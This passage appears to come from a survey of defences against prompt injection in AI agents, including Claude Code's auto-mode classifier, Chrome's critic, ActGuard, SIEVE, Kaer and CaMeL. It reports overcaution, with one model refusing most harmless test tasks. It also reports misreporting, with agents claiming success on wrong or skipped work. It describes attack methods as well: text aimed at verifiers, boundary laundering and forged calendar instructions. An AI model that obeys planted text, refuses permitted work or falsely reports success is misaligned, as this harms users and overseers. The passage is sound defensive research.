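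People seem to review plans more carefully than permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but 3% of permission requests. Many of the plan rejections are probably about software design rather than safety, but a person's time may still be better used reviewing one plan than a hundred commands.

The software developer Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. An attacker could also search for such gaps and use them repeatedly.

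Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode using real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. However, users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, such as changes to live databases, which would produce a gap even if both kinds of review were equally good.

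Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had shared some of these attacks with Anthropic beforehand. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. This suggests that the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had seen.

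### The 720-attempt test

The August post reports a prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The company tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts per system. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm to a real user, such as stolen data or financial fraud. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios. The table gives the success rates with and without each product's reviewer.

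| System | Without the reviewer | With the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The first column shows that the Claude models resisted almost all of these attacks without auto mode. The average success rate of 0.09% over three models corresponds to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, and the difference between that and the zero with auto mode could easily be chance. The test therefore doesn't show how well the classifier would protect a model that had been misled. A zero on a fixed set of attacks is limited evidence in any case, particularly when the attempts are ten repeats of each scenario.

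The Codex result is more informative about review, even though Anthropic included it to show that a competitor did worse. The rates correspond to 137 successes with full access and 42 with Auto-review, a reduction of 69%. In the formula's terms, the attack misled the agent about 19% of the time, and about 31% of those attacks then got through. Full access also removes the sandbox, so some of the reduction may be due to the sandbox rather than the reviewer. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 42 successful attacks the reviewer saw and approved, or how many never triggered a review.

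The comparison between the companies used the same scenarios, number of tries and browser tools, but the models and the surrounding software differed. Trajectory Labs built the browser tools, and the test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models at high effort, which should if anything have helped Codex. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so none of the tested systems faced attacks designed for it. Anthropic says that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before the post appeared, which could change the result.

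Willison wanted more independent confirmation, but contrary evidence came before the end of August. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported trying three variants of an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode, five times each, with success rates of 60% to 80% depending on the variant. Willison recounts that in a few runs the agent noticed the attack and tried to stop the harmful program, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

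Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. He paraphrases the company as describing it as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, adds that Anthropic doesn't expect a classifier to catch a determined attack whose steps each look harmless. Anthropic considers the real boundary to be operating-system isolation combined with limits on network access.

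That is a defensible position, and the March post had already warned of remaining risk. It is harder to reconcile with the August post's presentation of zero successes in 720 attempts. Fifteen tries can't establish how often such attacks would work in general, but they do show that some attacks outside the test succeed. Willison later accepted a reader's point that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the agent never followed an instruction from the attacker. A reviewer that looks for hijacked agents may miss an attack like this, since the agent is still pursuing the user's task.

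### Changes since August

Since version 2.1.283, Claude Code has started interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would also start in auto mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

The classifier has changed too, so the March error rates describe an older system. It now normally runs on Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6. It also reads the project's standing instructions to the agent. Before a command that could destroy unsaved work, Claude Code checks for any and gives the classifier the result. The classifier still does not see tool results by default. It reviews messages between agents as well as tool calls, which matters for pipelines because one agent's message can carry an attacker's request to the next.

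In most Claude Code sessions, a blocked agent now receives only a fixed message that the classifier blocked the action, without an explanation. Anthropic's documentation gives no reason for the change, but it resembles Gong and colleagues' suggestion to withhold details from whoever submitted a code change once a security problem comes up. As of OpenAI's May documentation, Codex's Auto-review still explains its denials. OpenAI reports that the agent then finds an acceptable way to continue in more than half of cases, which might happen less often without an explanation.

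Both companies advise against relying on the reviewer alone. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees. *Running Codex safely* describes how OpenAI, in its own use of Codex, also restricts which websites the agent can reach and how login credentials are stored. These restrictions still apply when the reviewer makes a mistake.

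## Reviewers shielded from untrusted content

Claude Code hides tool results from its classifier so that text planted in them can't mislead it. Google applies a similar idea in Chrome's browsing agent, which clicks, types and moves between websites for the user. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) announced the agent's reviewer, the User Alignment Critic, in December 2025. By August 2026 the critic was part of auto browse, Chrome's feature for automating web tasks, according to *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026).

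### One action in Chrome

Suppose a user asks the agent to buy a T-shirt. The planner, a Gemini model, reads the shop's page and proposes a step, such as adding a shirt to the cart. A customer review or advertisement on the page could contain an injection. Google trains the planner on known attacks and tells it to prioritize the user's instructions over anything on the page, but Parker considers any model that reads web content inherently vulnerable.

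Before Chrome carries out the step, the critic, a separate model also built with Gemini, checks whether it serves the user's goal. The critic compares the goal with metadata about the proposed step and receives none of the page's unfiltered content. If the step doesn't serve the goal, the critic vetoes it and sends feedback, and the planner tries another plan.

After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user. Parker doesn't say how many failures, whereas Claude Code and Codex set fixed limits on refusals. The planner may not be the best component to decide when to stop, because an attack may have misled it. But the critic still has to approve each new attempt.

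### What the critic can't see

In Bowers and colleagues' study, an attacker influenced a security agent with text in the code it reviewed. Chrome's critic is isolated from web page content, so an attacker can't influence it by writing on a page.

Parker claims only that the web can't poison the critic *directly*. The planner has read the page, and it chose the step that the metadata describes. If the metadata includes text the planner wrote, such as a message or a search term, a misled planner could pass the attacker's words to the critic. Google hasn't said which details the critic receives, so outsiders can't tell how much of the attacker's text could reach it this way.

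Isolating the critic from untrusted content also deprives it of evidence. The critic can easily recognise that opening the user's e-mail has nothing to do with buying a T-shirt, but it can't check whether the shirt in the cart is the one the user described, or whether the account number in a payment came from the genuine bill. Parker argues that the critic has less context but also a simpler job, since it only approves or rejects. Even that decision is hard, though, if it depends on a fact on the page the critic can't see.

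In the two-factor formula, isolating the reviewer should therefore lower the second factor for attacks that send the agent to do something unrelated, but it could raise that factor for attacks that change a detail within the requested task. The closest measurement comes from Yang and colleagues' study of coding agents. Hiding tool results made reviewers miss far more of the wrongly cancelled jobs, though none of those results contained an attacker's text.

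### Limits on websites, and confirmations

Google supplements the critic with limits on which sites the agent can read and act on. Browsers normally use a site's origin, roughly its web address, to stop other sites from reading or changing it. An agent that works across several sites with the user's logins could carry data over that boundary. Chrome therefore keeps two lists of origins for each session. The agent may read content from origins on the first list, and may also click and type on origins on the second. A gating function that doesn't read untrusted pages determines which origins are relevant to the task. Before the planner visits a new origin, a variant of the critic checks its relevance. A fixed rule also limits web addresses written by the model to known public ones, because an attacker could hide private data in an invented address.

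The first version tracked only the second list. That fits the results of *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026), which tested seven browsers in January and February and found that Gemini in Chrome read frames from other origins embedded in a page. The paper also says it's unclear how Chrome determines relevance, or how well its method would withstand malicious input.

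Even a perfect list of relevant origins would let some untrusted content through, because a site's own pages often include text from advertisers and other outsiders. Chrome can hide a frame that comes from an unrelated origin, but Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, points out that text written into the main page by an outside company's script carries the site's own origin. On 1,270 real pages, browsers' standard attribution method credited 58.7% of the third-party elements to the site itself.

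An attack can also stay within one site, for instance by getting the agent to post private account details in a public comment. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim et al., 2026) tested a research defence that asks the user to approve data flows between origins but doesn't check flows within one. Between 53% and 73% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. The test let the attacker dictate the model's output whenever untrusted text reached it, so these rates measure the attacks that origin rules don't block, and real attacks would succeed less often.

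The user is the last check. Chrome asks for confirmation before the agent visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password. The model never sees the password. Parker wrote that the agent "will try to pause" and get permission for purchases, messages and other consequential steps. Berschadski wrote that Chrome requires human approval before any high-stakes action. Google may have made this check stricter between the two posts, or the second post may just describe it more strongly.

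Confirmations can catch details the critic can't judge, because the user can look at the cart. But like Claude Code's permission requests, they become less effective the more often they appear.

### No published error rate for the critic

Google doesn't appear to have published any measurement of the critic alone. Parker reports that automated systems build malicious test sites and that the resulting attack success rate guides engineering changes, but gives no figures. Berschadski writes that the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly", but doesn't say how often it recognises one. Google also pays up to $20,000 to outsiders who demonstrate a breach of the agent's security boundaries.

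The outside test by Roesner and Kohlbrenner doesn't fill this gap, because the critic probably had no harmful action to judge. A simple instruction on a page failed to make auto browse act, which they attribute to the model's own guardrails. They weren't trying to build sophisticated injections, and they warn that a better one might have worked.

An ablation of the critic, with a count of the legitimate steps it vetoes, would show how much it contributes. The argument for the critic is sensible design reasoning, but nobody outside Google can check it without those figures.

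### Showing the reviewer some of the text

Two research designs give the reviewer more evidence and try to stop it from following instructions in what it reads. The first, *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), searches for the text that caused an action and has a verifier judge it.

Each time the agent proposes a tool call, it also predicts one to three tools that it might need next. If the next call uses a tool outside this prediction, ActGuard looks for the reason in the results of earlier calls. It splits them into short passages, picks the five most relevant, and removes each in turn to measure its influence. Let M be the log-probability per token of the chosen tool's name, minus that of the likeliest predicted tool. The score of a passage s is

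Δ(s) = M(with s) − M(without s)

If M is 2.0 with the passage and 0.5 without it (the numbers are invented), the score is 1.5, so the passage pushed the model towards the unexpected tool. Passages that score above zero go to the verifier. If the agent chose a predicted tool, ActGuard looks instead for passages that match the call's arguments, because an attacker can redirect a payment without changing the tool. Without this second search, the ASR on one group of tasks rose from 3.0% to 24.5%.

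ActGuard's verifier receives the user's request, the proposed call, the full history of tool results and the suspect passages with the text around them. Wang and colleagues tell it to treat the history as untrusted background, and it may mark only the suspect passages as injections. ActGuard masks whatever the verifier marks, and the agent proposes a new call from the cleaned history. The verifier reads the same tool results as the agent, so it isn't isolated from untrusted content. For protection, it relies on the label that presents those results as data.

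*SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a model as reviewer only when ordinary code can't decide. Before the agent starts, a model turns the user's request into a graph of expected tool calls and records where each argument should come from. If the request is to transfer $50, for example, the amount has to be 50. Code allows any call that matches the graph. Any other call goes to an adjudicator, a model that sees the user's request, selected evidence from earlier results and the call itself. Liang and colleagues instruct the adjudicator to accept facts from the evidence but never to treat the evidence as permission for a new goal.

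SIEVE combines the adjudicator's judgement with three cheaper signals:

score = 0.7c + 0.1s + 0.1p + 0.1(1 − r)

Here c is the adjudicator's rating of whether the task needs the call, s is the similarity between the request and the agent's stated reason, p is a fixed level of trust in the source, and r is a fixed risk rating for the tool. SIEVE approves the call if the score is 0.8 or above, blocks it if the score is 0.5 or below, and asks the user if the score is in between. In the tests, a model that saw only the original request answered in place of the user.

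The adjudicator dominates this score. If all four quantities run from 0 to 1, the score is at least 0.7 when c is 1, so the other signals can send the call to the user but can't block it. When c is 0, the score is at most 0.3 and SIEVE always blocks the call.

### Results against undefended agents

Wang and colleagues tested ActGuard on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 60 tasks and 560 injection cases in which agents often have to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. Liang and colleagues used 320 attacks from AgentLure, where the right action depends on what the agent reads during the task. Each cell gives the result without the defence and then with it.

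| Defence and agent's model | ASR | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActGuard, GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% → 2.1% | 46.7% → 48.3% | 35.4% → 47.5% |
| ActGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1% → 2.3% | 5.0% → 26.7% | 7.7% → 26.1% |
| ActGuard, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5.4% → 0% | 70.0% → 60.0% | 67.7% → 57.5% |
| SIEVE, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.1% → 5.9% | 100% → 97.5% | 47.5% → 43.8% |
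| SIEVE, Kimi K2.6 | 21.6% → 4.7% | 97.5% → 95.0% | 34.1% → 39.4% |
| SIEVE, GPT-5.4 mini | 22.5% → 2.5% | 90.0% → 85.0% | 31.9% → 20.6% |

Both defences greatly reduced the ASR with every model. They were tested on different benchmarks, so their results cannot be compared, and some of the changes in utility need explaining.

ActGuard raised Gemini's completion rate from 5% to 27% when no attack was present, which a security check shouldn't do. ActGuard also gives the agent new instructions. One is to keep using tools until it has finished the task, which may well account for the improvement. Another is to distrust external content, so some of the drop in ASR may come from the instructions instead of the verifier. Wang and colleagues didn't test the instructions without the verifier.

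The trade-off is clearest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model that resisted attacks best by itself. ActGuard stopped all 30 attacks that had succeeded without it, but the agent completed 57 fewer of the user's tasks across the 560 attacked runs. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the type of attack, since a stolen password could easily do more harm than 57 failed tasks, while an unwanted calendar entry wouldn't.

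SIEVE comes closer to a proper ablation of the reviewer. In a separate test on AgentDojo, an older benchmark, with the model Kimi K2, SIEVE's graph and other signals cut the ASR from 29.5% to 4.95%, and adding the adjudicator's rating cut it to 0.53%. The rating also raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 66% to 83%, which matters because strict plans tend to block too much legitimate work. On AgentLure, IPIGuard, a defence that plans its tool calls in advance, had an even lower ASR than SIEVE, 2.8%, but completed only 42.5% of tasks with no attack present.

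A reviewer can apparently recognise injections even when it runs on the same model as the agent. SIEVE's adjudicator uses the agent's own model by default. ActGuard normally uses GPT-5-mini as its verifier, but Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini check an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. It found 98.5% of the malicious passages, slightly more than any of the three other verifiers. But about 31% of the passages it flagged were harmless, compared with 12.5% for GPT-5-mini, and the agent completed only 24% of tasks under attack instead of 47.5%.

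The defences increase token use moderately and running time more. ActGuard raised the price-weighted token count by 26% and nearly doubled the average time per task, from 53.5 to 105.7 seconds, mostly because of the passage scoring. (The paper's cost table lists DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent's model, but its success rates are those for GPT-4o-mini.) SIEVE used 17,837 tokens per task on AgentLure, including 4,833 for the defence. If the agent would otherwise have used the remaining 13,000, the defence added about 37%.

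SIEVE sends only some monitored calls to the adjudicator. Compared with a version that sent every monitored call, it made 43% fewer adjudicator calls but used only 11.5% fewer tokens, because the agent's own work and the graph used the same number of tokens either way. Both versions completed 97.5% of the unattacked tasks. Liang and colleagues don't report the ASR of the version that sent every call, so we can't tell from this comparison whether skipping some calls lets any attacks through.

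### Text aimed at the verifier

A reviewer that reads untrusted text can be attacked through that text, which isolation prevents. Wang and colleagues tested such an attack by adding an instruction to each injection that told any safety auditor to treat the text as harmless. With GPT-5-mini as the verifier, the ASR fell from 2.14% to 1.55%, and with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it stayed at 2.32%. A DeepSeek verifier also resisted the instruction, and all three detected slightly more of the malicious passages than they had without it. The instruction may have made the injections easier to recognise, because a shop's product listing would not normally address an auditor.

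This result is encouraging, but the added instruction was the same every time, and nobody refined it against the verifier. Text aimed at the security agent in Bowers and colleagues' study was far more effective. That agent ran on an older model and read code instead of labelled passages, so either the model or the labelling could explain the difference. Giving one verifier the same text with and without the data label would help separate these explanations.

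Wang and colleagues also repeated an injection many times to fill the five slots for suspect passages. The attack success rate didn't rise, because a passage that escaped one audit could be caught at the next bad call. But with many copies, the agent ran out of attempts and completed fewer tasks, so an attacker who only wants to stop the work can succeed more easily.

SIEVE faced a better-informed attacker, Kimi K2.6, which rewrote every injection after seeing the adjudicator's scoring policy, the decision threshold and a record of how SIEVE had handled the original. The ASR rose from 5.9% (19 successes) to 7.5% (24 successes). The attacker could rewrite each injection only once and had to keep the same target action and text location, whereas a real attacker could try repeatedly and change both.

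### When the user has asked the agent to follow the attacker's text

Liang and colleagues examined all 19 of the original attacks that got past SIEVE. They found that in each one, the user had asked the agent to carry out a task described elsewhere, and the attacker had replaced the whole description. In 17 of the 19, the false text was in a handoff, a workflow or a skill (a set of reusable instructions for an agent), all of which agents are supposed to follow.

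In one example, the user asks the agent to complete the action item in a calendar event called "Introductory Meeting". The attacker has replaced the event's description with an instruction to share a budget file with an outsider and give them edit access. The agent reads the instruction and proposes to share the file. The adjudicator approves because the user asked for the action item and this is the only one in the event.

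The adjudicator reasonably judged whether the action matched the request. If a user asks to send $50 to a named account, the request specifies the right payment, and a reviewer can check the action against it. But a request to follow the instructions in an event authorises whatever those instructions are, so whoever controls the event also controls which actions match. For these attacks, the second factor in the two-factor formula is close to 1 even with an excellent reviewer. A reviewer could lower it by refusing all requests of this kind, but it would then refuse genuine ones too.

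Chrome's critic would face the same problem with less information. Given the goal of completing an action item and a proposal to share a file, it couldn't tell a forged event from a real one. ActGuard's verifier could read the event, but its instructions are to accept normal steps of the user's task. One of the examples it receives is a bill that names an account for payment, which it should treat as harmless, and a forged bill with the attacker's account number would look the same. Wang and colleagues didn't test ActGuard on AgentLure, so its low ASR may not extend to these attacks.

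Asking the user more often would help in some of these cases. SIEVE rates sharing a file as fairly risky, at 0.7, and looking one up as safe, at 0.2. This rating has a weight of only 0.1, so the difference changes the score by just 0.05, which a confident adjudicator can easily outweigh. A rule that always asked before sharing files outside the company would have required the user to approve sharing the budget file. The user might still say yes because, as Liang and colleagues note, even the user may not know what the event originally said.

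They conclude that the agent needs some outside evidence of what is genuine. Wang and Mannby's grounded verifier relied on such evidence, an original record that the attacker couldn't alter. For the calendar event, the evidence could be a copy signed by the organiser, provided no attacker had taken over the organiser's account.

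## Rules enforced by code in place of a reviewer's judgement

SIEVE lets ordinary code approve the tool calls that match its plan and asks a model about the rest. Other designs rely much more on code. Developers, or a model that hasn't yet read anything untrusted, decide in advance which agents may run, in what order and with what data, and a program blocks everything else.

An attacker can't persuade such a program to make an exception. The second factor in the two-factor formula is zero for an action that the rules forbid, provided the code works, and one for a harmful action that they allow. Chrome's limits on which sites its agent may use work the same way.

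### Plans that change during the work

A fixed plan is easy to enforce but breaks when a file is missing or a tool fails. Many orchestrators therefore revise their plans based on what the agents report, so a compromised agent could steer the whole system. In *Kaer*, Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) built a system meant to prevent this and compared it with two others on Cintra, their own set of 14 tasks. Each task has an obstacle that appears only during the work, such as a broken document reader.

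The three systems differ mainly in what the planner may read. In Magentic-One, which has no defence, the orchestrator reads every agent's reply, chooses the next agent and writes its instructions. ControlValve uses the same orchestrator, which still reads every reply, but derives two checks from the task before work starts: a grammar of the permitted sequences of agents, and a set of model-written rules about the instructions each agent may receive. A call to an agent goes ahead only if it passes both checks.

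Kaer's planner reads nothing the agents write. It makes a plan from the user's task, a list of agents and a list of the capabilities the user allows. Code accepts the plan only if each agent uses permitted capabilities and sends its output only to permitted agents. A gateway then blocks any tool call outside the current subtask's capabilities.

When an agent fails in Kaer, it must choose the reason from a fixed list of 12, such as a missing input or a refused login. The planner receives this reason and repairs the plan using seven fixed operations, which include running a subtask again, adding one or giving it to another agent. The new plan has to pass the same checks. A malicious agent therefore has no way to ask the planner to run a planted script.

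In the attack trials, the agent that reads files was malicious and pursued one of 14 goals, such as deleting data or ending the task early. Each system faced 820 attacks per model, plus 70 attack-free runs to measure utility. Mallick and colleagues report security as the share of attacks that failed, so Kaer's 92.3% with GPT-5.6-sol corresponds to an attack success rate (ASR) of 7.7%.

| System | ASR, GPT-5.6-sol | ASR, GPT-5.6-terra | ASR, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Utility, GPT-5.6-sol | Utility, GPT-5.6-terra | Utility, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
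|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 65.0% | 52.2% | 49.9% | 91.4% | 78.6% | 84.3% |
| ControlValve, grammar only | 57.8% | 40.9% | 39.8% | 75.7% | 68.6% | 55.7% |
| ControlValve | 30.2% | 19.6% | 21.3% | 54.3% | 34.3% | 54.3% |
| Kaer, reasons in free text | 24.3% | 23.7% | 27.7% | 74.3% | 60.0% | 51.4% |
| Kaer | 7.7% | 12.0% | 20.1% | 64.3% | 65.7% | 41.4% |

Much of Kaer's advantage comes from withholding the agents' words. Letting a failing agent give its reason in free text tripled the attack success rate with GPT-5.6-sol. With the other two models, this change left Kaer slightly worse than ControlValve.

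Most of ControlValve's protection came from its rules about instructions. The grammar alone lowered Magentic-One's attack success rate by 7 to 11 percentage points, and the rules lowered it by another 18 to 28. With the two GPT models, the rules also blocked a lot of legitimate work, because ControlValve sets them before anyone knows what the obstacles will be. The rules also can't catch a step that the orchestrator leaves out. Attacks aimed at dropping a needed agent from the plan succeeded 80% of the time against ControlValve with GPT-5.6-sol, and never against Kaer.

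With DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kaer stopped only ten more of the 820 attacks than ControlValve did, and it completed nine fewer of the 70 ordinary runs. The attacks in Cintra target replanning, the part of the system that Kaer protects. Mallick and colleagues measured utility only in runs without an attack, so the table doesn't show how often a system that resisted an attack also finished the user's task.

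### Wrong results that the planner never sees

Kaer's planner treats a subtask as finished when the agent reports success. With GPT-5.6-sol, a malicious agent that skipped its work and reported success caused an undetected wrong answer in 34% of trials. The same attack never worked on Magentic-One with that model, because its orchestrator reads the reply and can detect that the work is missing.

The same problem occurs without an attacker. Agents running on DeepSeek V4 Pro often reported success when their results were wrong, for instance after listing only some of a program's failing tests. Magentic-One completed most of the tasks on which this happened. Kaer's planner also misses useful facts, because an agent can report that data is missing but not where to find it. On six of the 14 tasks, Kaer rarely succeeded with the two GPT models, mostly for this reason.

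The output of a successful subtask still goes to the next agent, which may use its own permissions to carry out any instructions planted in that output. In the main test, the malicious agent chose whether to report success or failure. When Mallick and colleagues made it always report success, Kaer's attack success rate with GPT-5.6-sol rose from 7.7% to 13.4%. The higher figure is a better guide to Kaer's security, because an attacker who knew the design would probably always report success.

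Mallick and colleagues then put back a reviewer, a model that compares each successful output with the agent's instructions and either accepts it or rejects it for one of the fixed reasons. In the always-success test, this cut the ASR to 3.2% with both GPT models, and utility stayed about the same. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the system completed 38 of 70 ordinary runs, up from 29. Most of the attacks that still worked aimed to move a subtask to a particular agent, and the planner moved it there after the reviewer rejected the malicious agent's output. The researchers report no test with text written to fool this reviewer.

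### CaMeL, and what changes when agents exchange messages

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues designed in 2025 for a single agent, also plans before reading anything untrusted. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Julie a summary of the job applicants in a database. A planning model reads only this request and writes a Python program that queries the database, calls a second model to summarise the result and sends Julie the summary. The second model has no tools. An instruction planted in the database can distort the summary but can't add a step to the program.

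CaMeL labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Policies written as Python functions check the labels on the data going into each tool call before it runs. A policy could, for example, stop the program from e-mailing private data to someone who isn't allowed to see it.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided the same kind of job among an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. Each ran CaMeL with no policies switched on. An instruction planted in the database still got the applicants' details sent to an outsider. The orchestrator's program put the summary, which contained the planted instruction, into its message to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treats such messages as the user's request, so it added a step that e-mailed the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary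 laundering.

They also argue that it can happen in almost any hierarchy of agents. Suppose one agent has a tool that returns untrusted data. If that agent has a sub-agent, some user requests will lead it to include the data in the sub-agent's instructions. If it only has an agent above it, the higher agent can receive the data from one call and include it in the instructions for the next. In both cases, untrusted data reaches a planning model even though every agent follows CaMeL's rules.

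Multi-CaMeL splits each message into an instruction, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and data, which travels separately in named variables hidden from that model. The software that runs the sender's program rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In one example, the notification agent receives only the instruction to send the supplied text, and its program fetches the text when it runs. The data keeps its labels, so policies can still apply to it.

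To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo by dividing AgentDojo's tools among several sub-agents. They ran 949 attacked cases for each model and setup. The table gives the results without CaMeL, with CaMeL in each agent, and with Multi-CaMeL. The average utilities are unweighted means of the published results.

| Model | ASR | Utility, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% → 0% → 0% | 86.6% → 73.2% → 66.0% |
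| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% → 0% → 0% | 69.1% → 53.6% → 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% → 0.5% → 0% | 78.4% → 38.1% → 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% → 0.4% → 0% | 76.3% → 42.3% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% → 0% → 0% | 27.8% → 13.4% → 7.2% |
| Average | 12.9% → 0.2% → 0% | 67.6% → 44.1% → 35.5% |

Running CaMeL in each agent already stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks. The published rates imply that about nine of the 4,745 attacks still succeeded, all through boundary laundering, and Multi-CaMeL stopped those too. Multi-CaMeL could help more against an attacker who deliberately targets the messages between agents, which AgentDojo's fixed attacks weren't designed to do.

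### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe Multi-CaMeL's additional reduction in task success as modest, compared with running CaMeL in each agent. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL in each agent lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points, and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 on average, for a total of about 25. On MultiAgentDojo, the additional reduction was about 9 points and the total about 32.

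The two models that gained the most security, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also lost the most utility. GPT-5.5 lost about 21 points of utility on MultiAgentDojo and gained no measurable security, since none of the attacks had worked on it to begin with. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating that result as evidence of general robustness, because stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model in other tests. Fable 5's low utility came instead from refusing 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because the environment resembled a security test.

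Most of the other failures occurred because the program was already fixed before it received the data. Sometimes a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for different ones, and the orchestrator's program continued as normal. Kaer's planner has the same weakness.

Real work may suit fixed plans even less than these tests did. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan or policy, according to *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026). On the more changeable tasks in *AgentDyn* (2026), every defence built on GPT-4o lost a lot of utility. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, reports that CaMeL completed none of those tasks.

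Turning on policies reduces task completion further. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran single-agent CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and it completed 32 of 48 runs without policies and 18 with them. They also sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack by what the attack needed. In 97 of them, the attack needed a step that the agent's plan would never contain, so fixing the plan in advance is usually enough to stop an attack. In the other 47, the plan could already contain every step the attacker needed, and only a check on the data could stop the attack.

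Such checks are reliable only if the software tracks the data correctly. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can leave a value labelled as trusted even though untrusted data determined it. CaMeL also treats untrusted text as trusted once a program has inserted it into a longer string. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation inherits the first flaw. The second, if it remains, would be more serious for Multi-CaMeL, because programs often build messages to other agents by inserting text into longer strings.

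### Enforcing permissions and judging content

Many systems combine code with judgement. Paul and Nandy tested four defences on a six-agent system for analysing financial documents and report that together they cut the success rate of injections from 31.2% to 4.2%. Two enforce permissions by having agents reject messages without a valid signature and by limiting each agent to the tools its role requires. The other two judge content or behaviour. A sanitiser at each agent's boundary applies fixed checks on format and length and uses a trained classifier to look for instructions in data, while a monitoring agent looks for unusual patterns of communication.

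| Defence | Kind | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Manipulating the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four | – | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | Permission | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Restricted tools | Permission | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Sanitiser | Mostly judgement | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Anomaly detection | Judgement | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
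| All four | Both | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Injections in tool outputs succeeded most often, and the permission defences did little against them. Signatures made no difference, because the planted text comes from outside and a genuine agent passes it on. Restricting tools stopped every attempt to use a forbidden tool, but an agent can still do a lot of harm with its permitted tools. The sanitiser was much more effective. Paul and Nandy don't separate its classifier from its format and length checks, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from judgement.

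Because misled agents can still sign their messages, the drop from 31% to 2.8% suggests that most of the test messages lacked a valid signature. The overall figure of 4.2% doesn't match the table, since weighting the last row by the number of attack types in each column gives about 3.2%. Paul and Nandy used models from 2024 and a fixed set of attacks. They report a false alarm rate of 2.3% for the classifier but don't report utility.

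*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) directly compares the two approaches in a small test of a single agent on GPT-5.6-terra. Only one of 43 attacks succeeded without a defence. Limiting the agent to the tools required by the user's request stopped that attack, while a model that judged each tool call let it through. The agent failed three of 52 harmless tasks with the tool limit, six with the judge and four with neither. These numbers are too small to show which approach is better.

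Permissions can also widen as work passes from agent to agent, if each sub-agent inherits everything its orchestrator may do. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that narrows the permissions and budget at each handoff. The system also considers what has already happened in the session, since several permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one. With these limits, utility on AgentDojo was 8.6 points lower in one setting and 13.9 points lower in another.

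Microsoft has begun to add provenance tracking to its products. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), its Agent Framework can label content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and check the labels before each tool call. Anything derived from several sources gets the most restrictive combination of their labels. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an agent that answers Alex's e-mail using one message that only Alex and Priya may read and another that only Alex and Marco may read:

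{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't send the answer to Marco without asking Alex.

These labels are awkward for the company that lets strangers request changes to its code. A rule that an agent may not write files after reading untrusted content would stop an injection in a request, but would also stop the agent from writing the change the stranger legitimately asked for. Microsoft's framework can ask a person to approve blocked calls, which brings back the problem of people who approve almost everything. The feature is still experimental, and by default it treats unlabelled data sources as trusted.

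### Harm that the rules allow

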